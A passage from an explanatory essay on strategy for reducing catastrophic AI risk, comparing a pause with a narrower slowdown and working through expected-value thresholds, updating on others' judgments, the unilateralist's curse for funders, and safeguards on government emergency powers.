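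Dickens and Todd disagree less in practice than this suggests. Both want more people talking to policymakers, and both want governments to work out how a halt would operate before they need one. Dickens's main recommendations also don't depend on his support for a moratorium. The two differ most on how much to ask for. Todd thinks one extra year when AI begins to speed up its own development would reduce the risk significantly, have little downside and be much easier to get than an indefinite pause.

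The weakness of Todd's approach is that people may accept a measure precisely because it restrains nobody. If the danger is as great as Dickens believes, many such measures could still leave companies free to build a system that kills everyone. Dickens's approach is weak because it depends heavily on his being right about AI.

### How sure must someone be to choose the bold option?

Suppose a bold strategy does 4 units of good if one view of AI is right and 3 units of harm if it is wrong, while a safe one does 1 unit of good either way. If someone gives the view a probability *p*, the bold strategy is worth

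4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3

on average. This is more than 1 only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

| Confidence in the view | Bold strategy | Safe strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | +1 |
| 50% | +0.5 | +1 |
| 57% | +1 | +1 |
| 70% | +1.9 | +1 |

Between 43% and 57%, the bold strategy is better than doing nothing but worse than the safe one. Advocates can easily miss this if they compare their plan only with inaction.

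Someone who is 70% confident in the bold view should choose the bold strategy, but other people's decisions may be a reason for less confidence. Suppose the two views started out equally likely, and each group that studies the question has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. A group that favours the bold view should then be 70% confident in it. If it learns that another group independently studied the question and rejected the view, its confidence should fall to 50%, which makes the safe strategy better. If two other groups did so, its confidence should fall to 30%, which makes the bold strategy worse than doing nothing. This applies only if the other groups rejected the view itself, rather than lacking the money or staff to act on it.

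Learning more before choosing a strategy can greatly improve the expected result. Someone with 50% confidence that the bold strategy would work, who could find out for certain first, would choose it half the time and the safe one the other half, for an average of 2.5 units instead of 1. Real research would rarely give a certain answer, and waiting is risky if AGI is near. But if a few months of work could show whether a plan is likely to backfire, that work would usually be worth doing before an irreversible step.

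### What differs for an individual, a funder and a government?

An individual can work on one strategy and leave the rest to other people, and can quit a bold job that turns out to be a mistake. Todd advises looking for a job at an organisation working on one of his priorities. Many of these priorities need managers, lawyers and communications staff as well as researchers. People who don't want to change jobs can donate or help others move into this work. He estimates that thousands of people work full time on these priorities, compared with more than 100,000 who are making AI more capable. Individuals should be most careful about irreversible acts they can carry out alone, because nobody else can stop them.

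A funder chooses for many people at once, so it has more reason to back work based on several views of the risk and aimed at several points on the path to catastrophe. It can also pay sceptics to look for ways a bold project might backfire. But funders also face the unilateralist's curse. If ten of them consider a harmful project and each has a 5% chance of approving it by mistake, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will fund it. This will matter more as new donors arrive from Anthropic and OpenAI. Funders could reduce the danger by telling one another why they rejected a proposal, provided that newcomers treat the reasons as evidence rather than as a veto. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving has the opposite problem, because its refusal alone can nearly block a good project.

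Governments can use lawful coercion, which makes both their successes and their mistakes larger. They also act alone more often than it seems, because a measure with majority support at home can still put other countries at risk without their agreement, as an attack on a foreign data centre would. Before taking such a drastic step, a government should consult others that would bear the consequences, including some that are not its allies. At home, it should begin with measures it can adjust, such as outside testing and a register of large chip clusters, and reserve emergency powers for dangers it has defined in advance. Because a later government will inherit those powers, the law should require officials to give notice and reasons and to let companies reply, and the powers should expire unless the legislature renews them.
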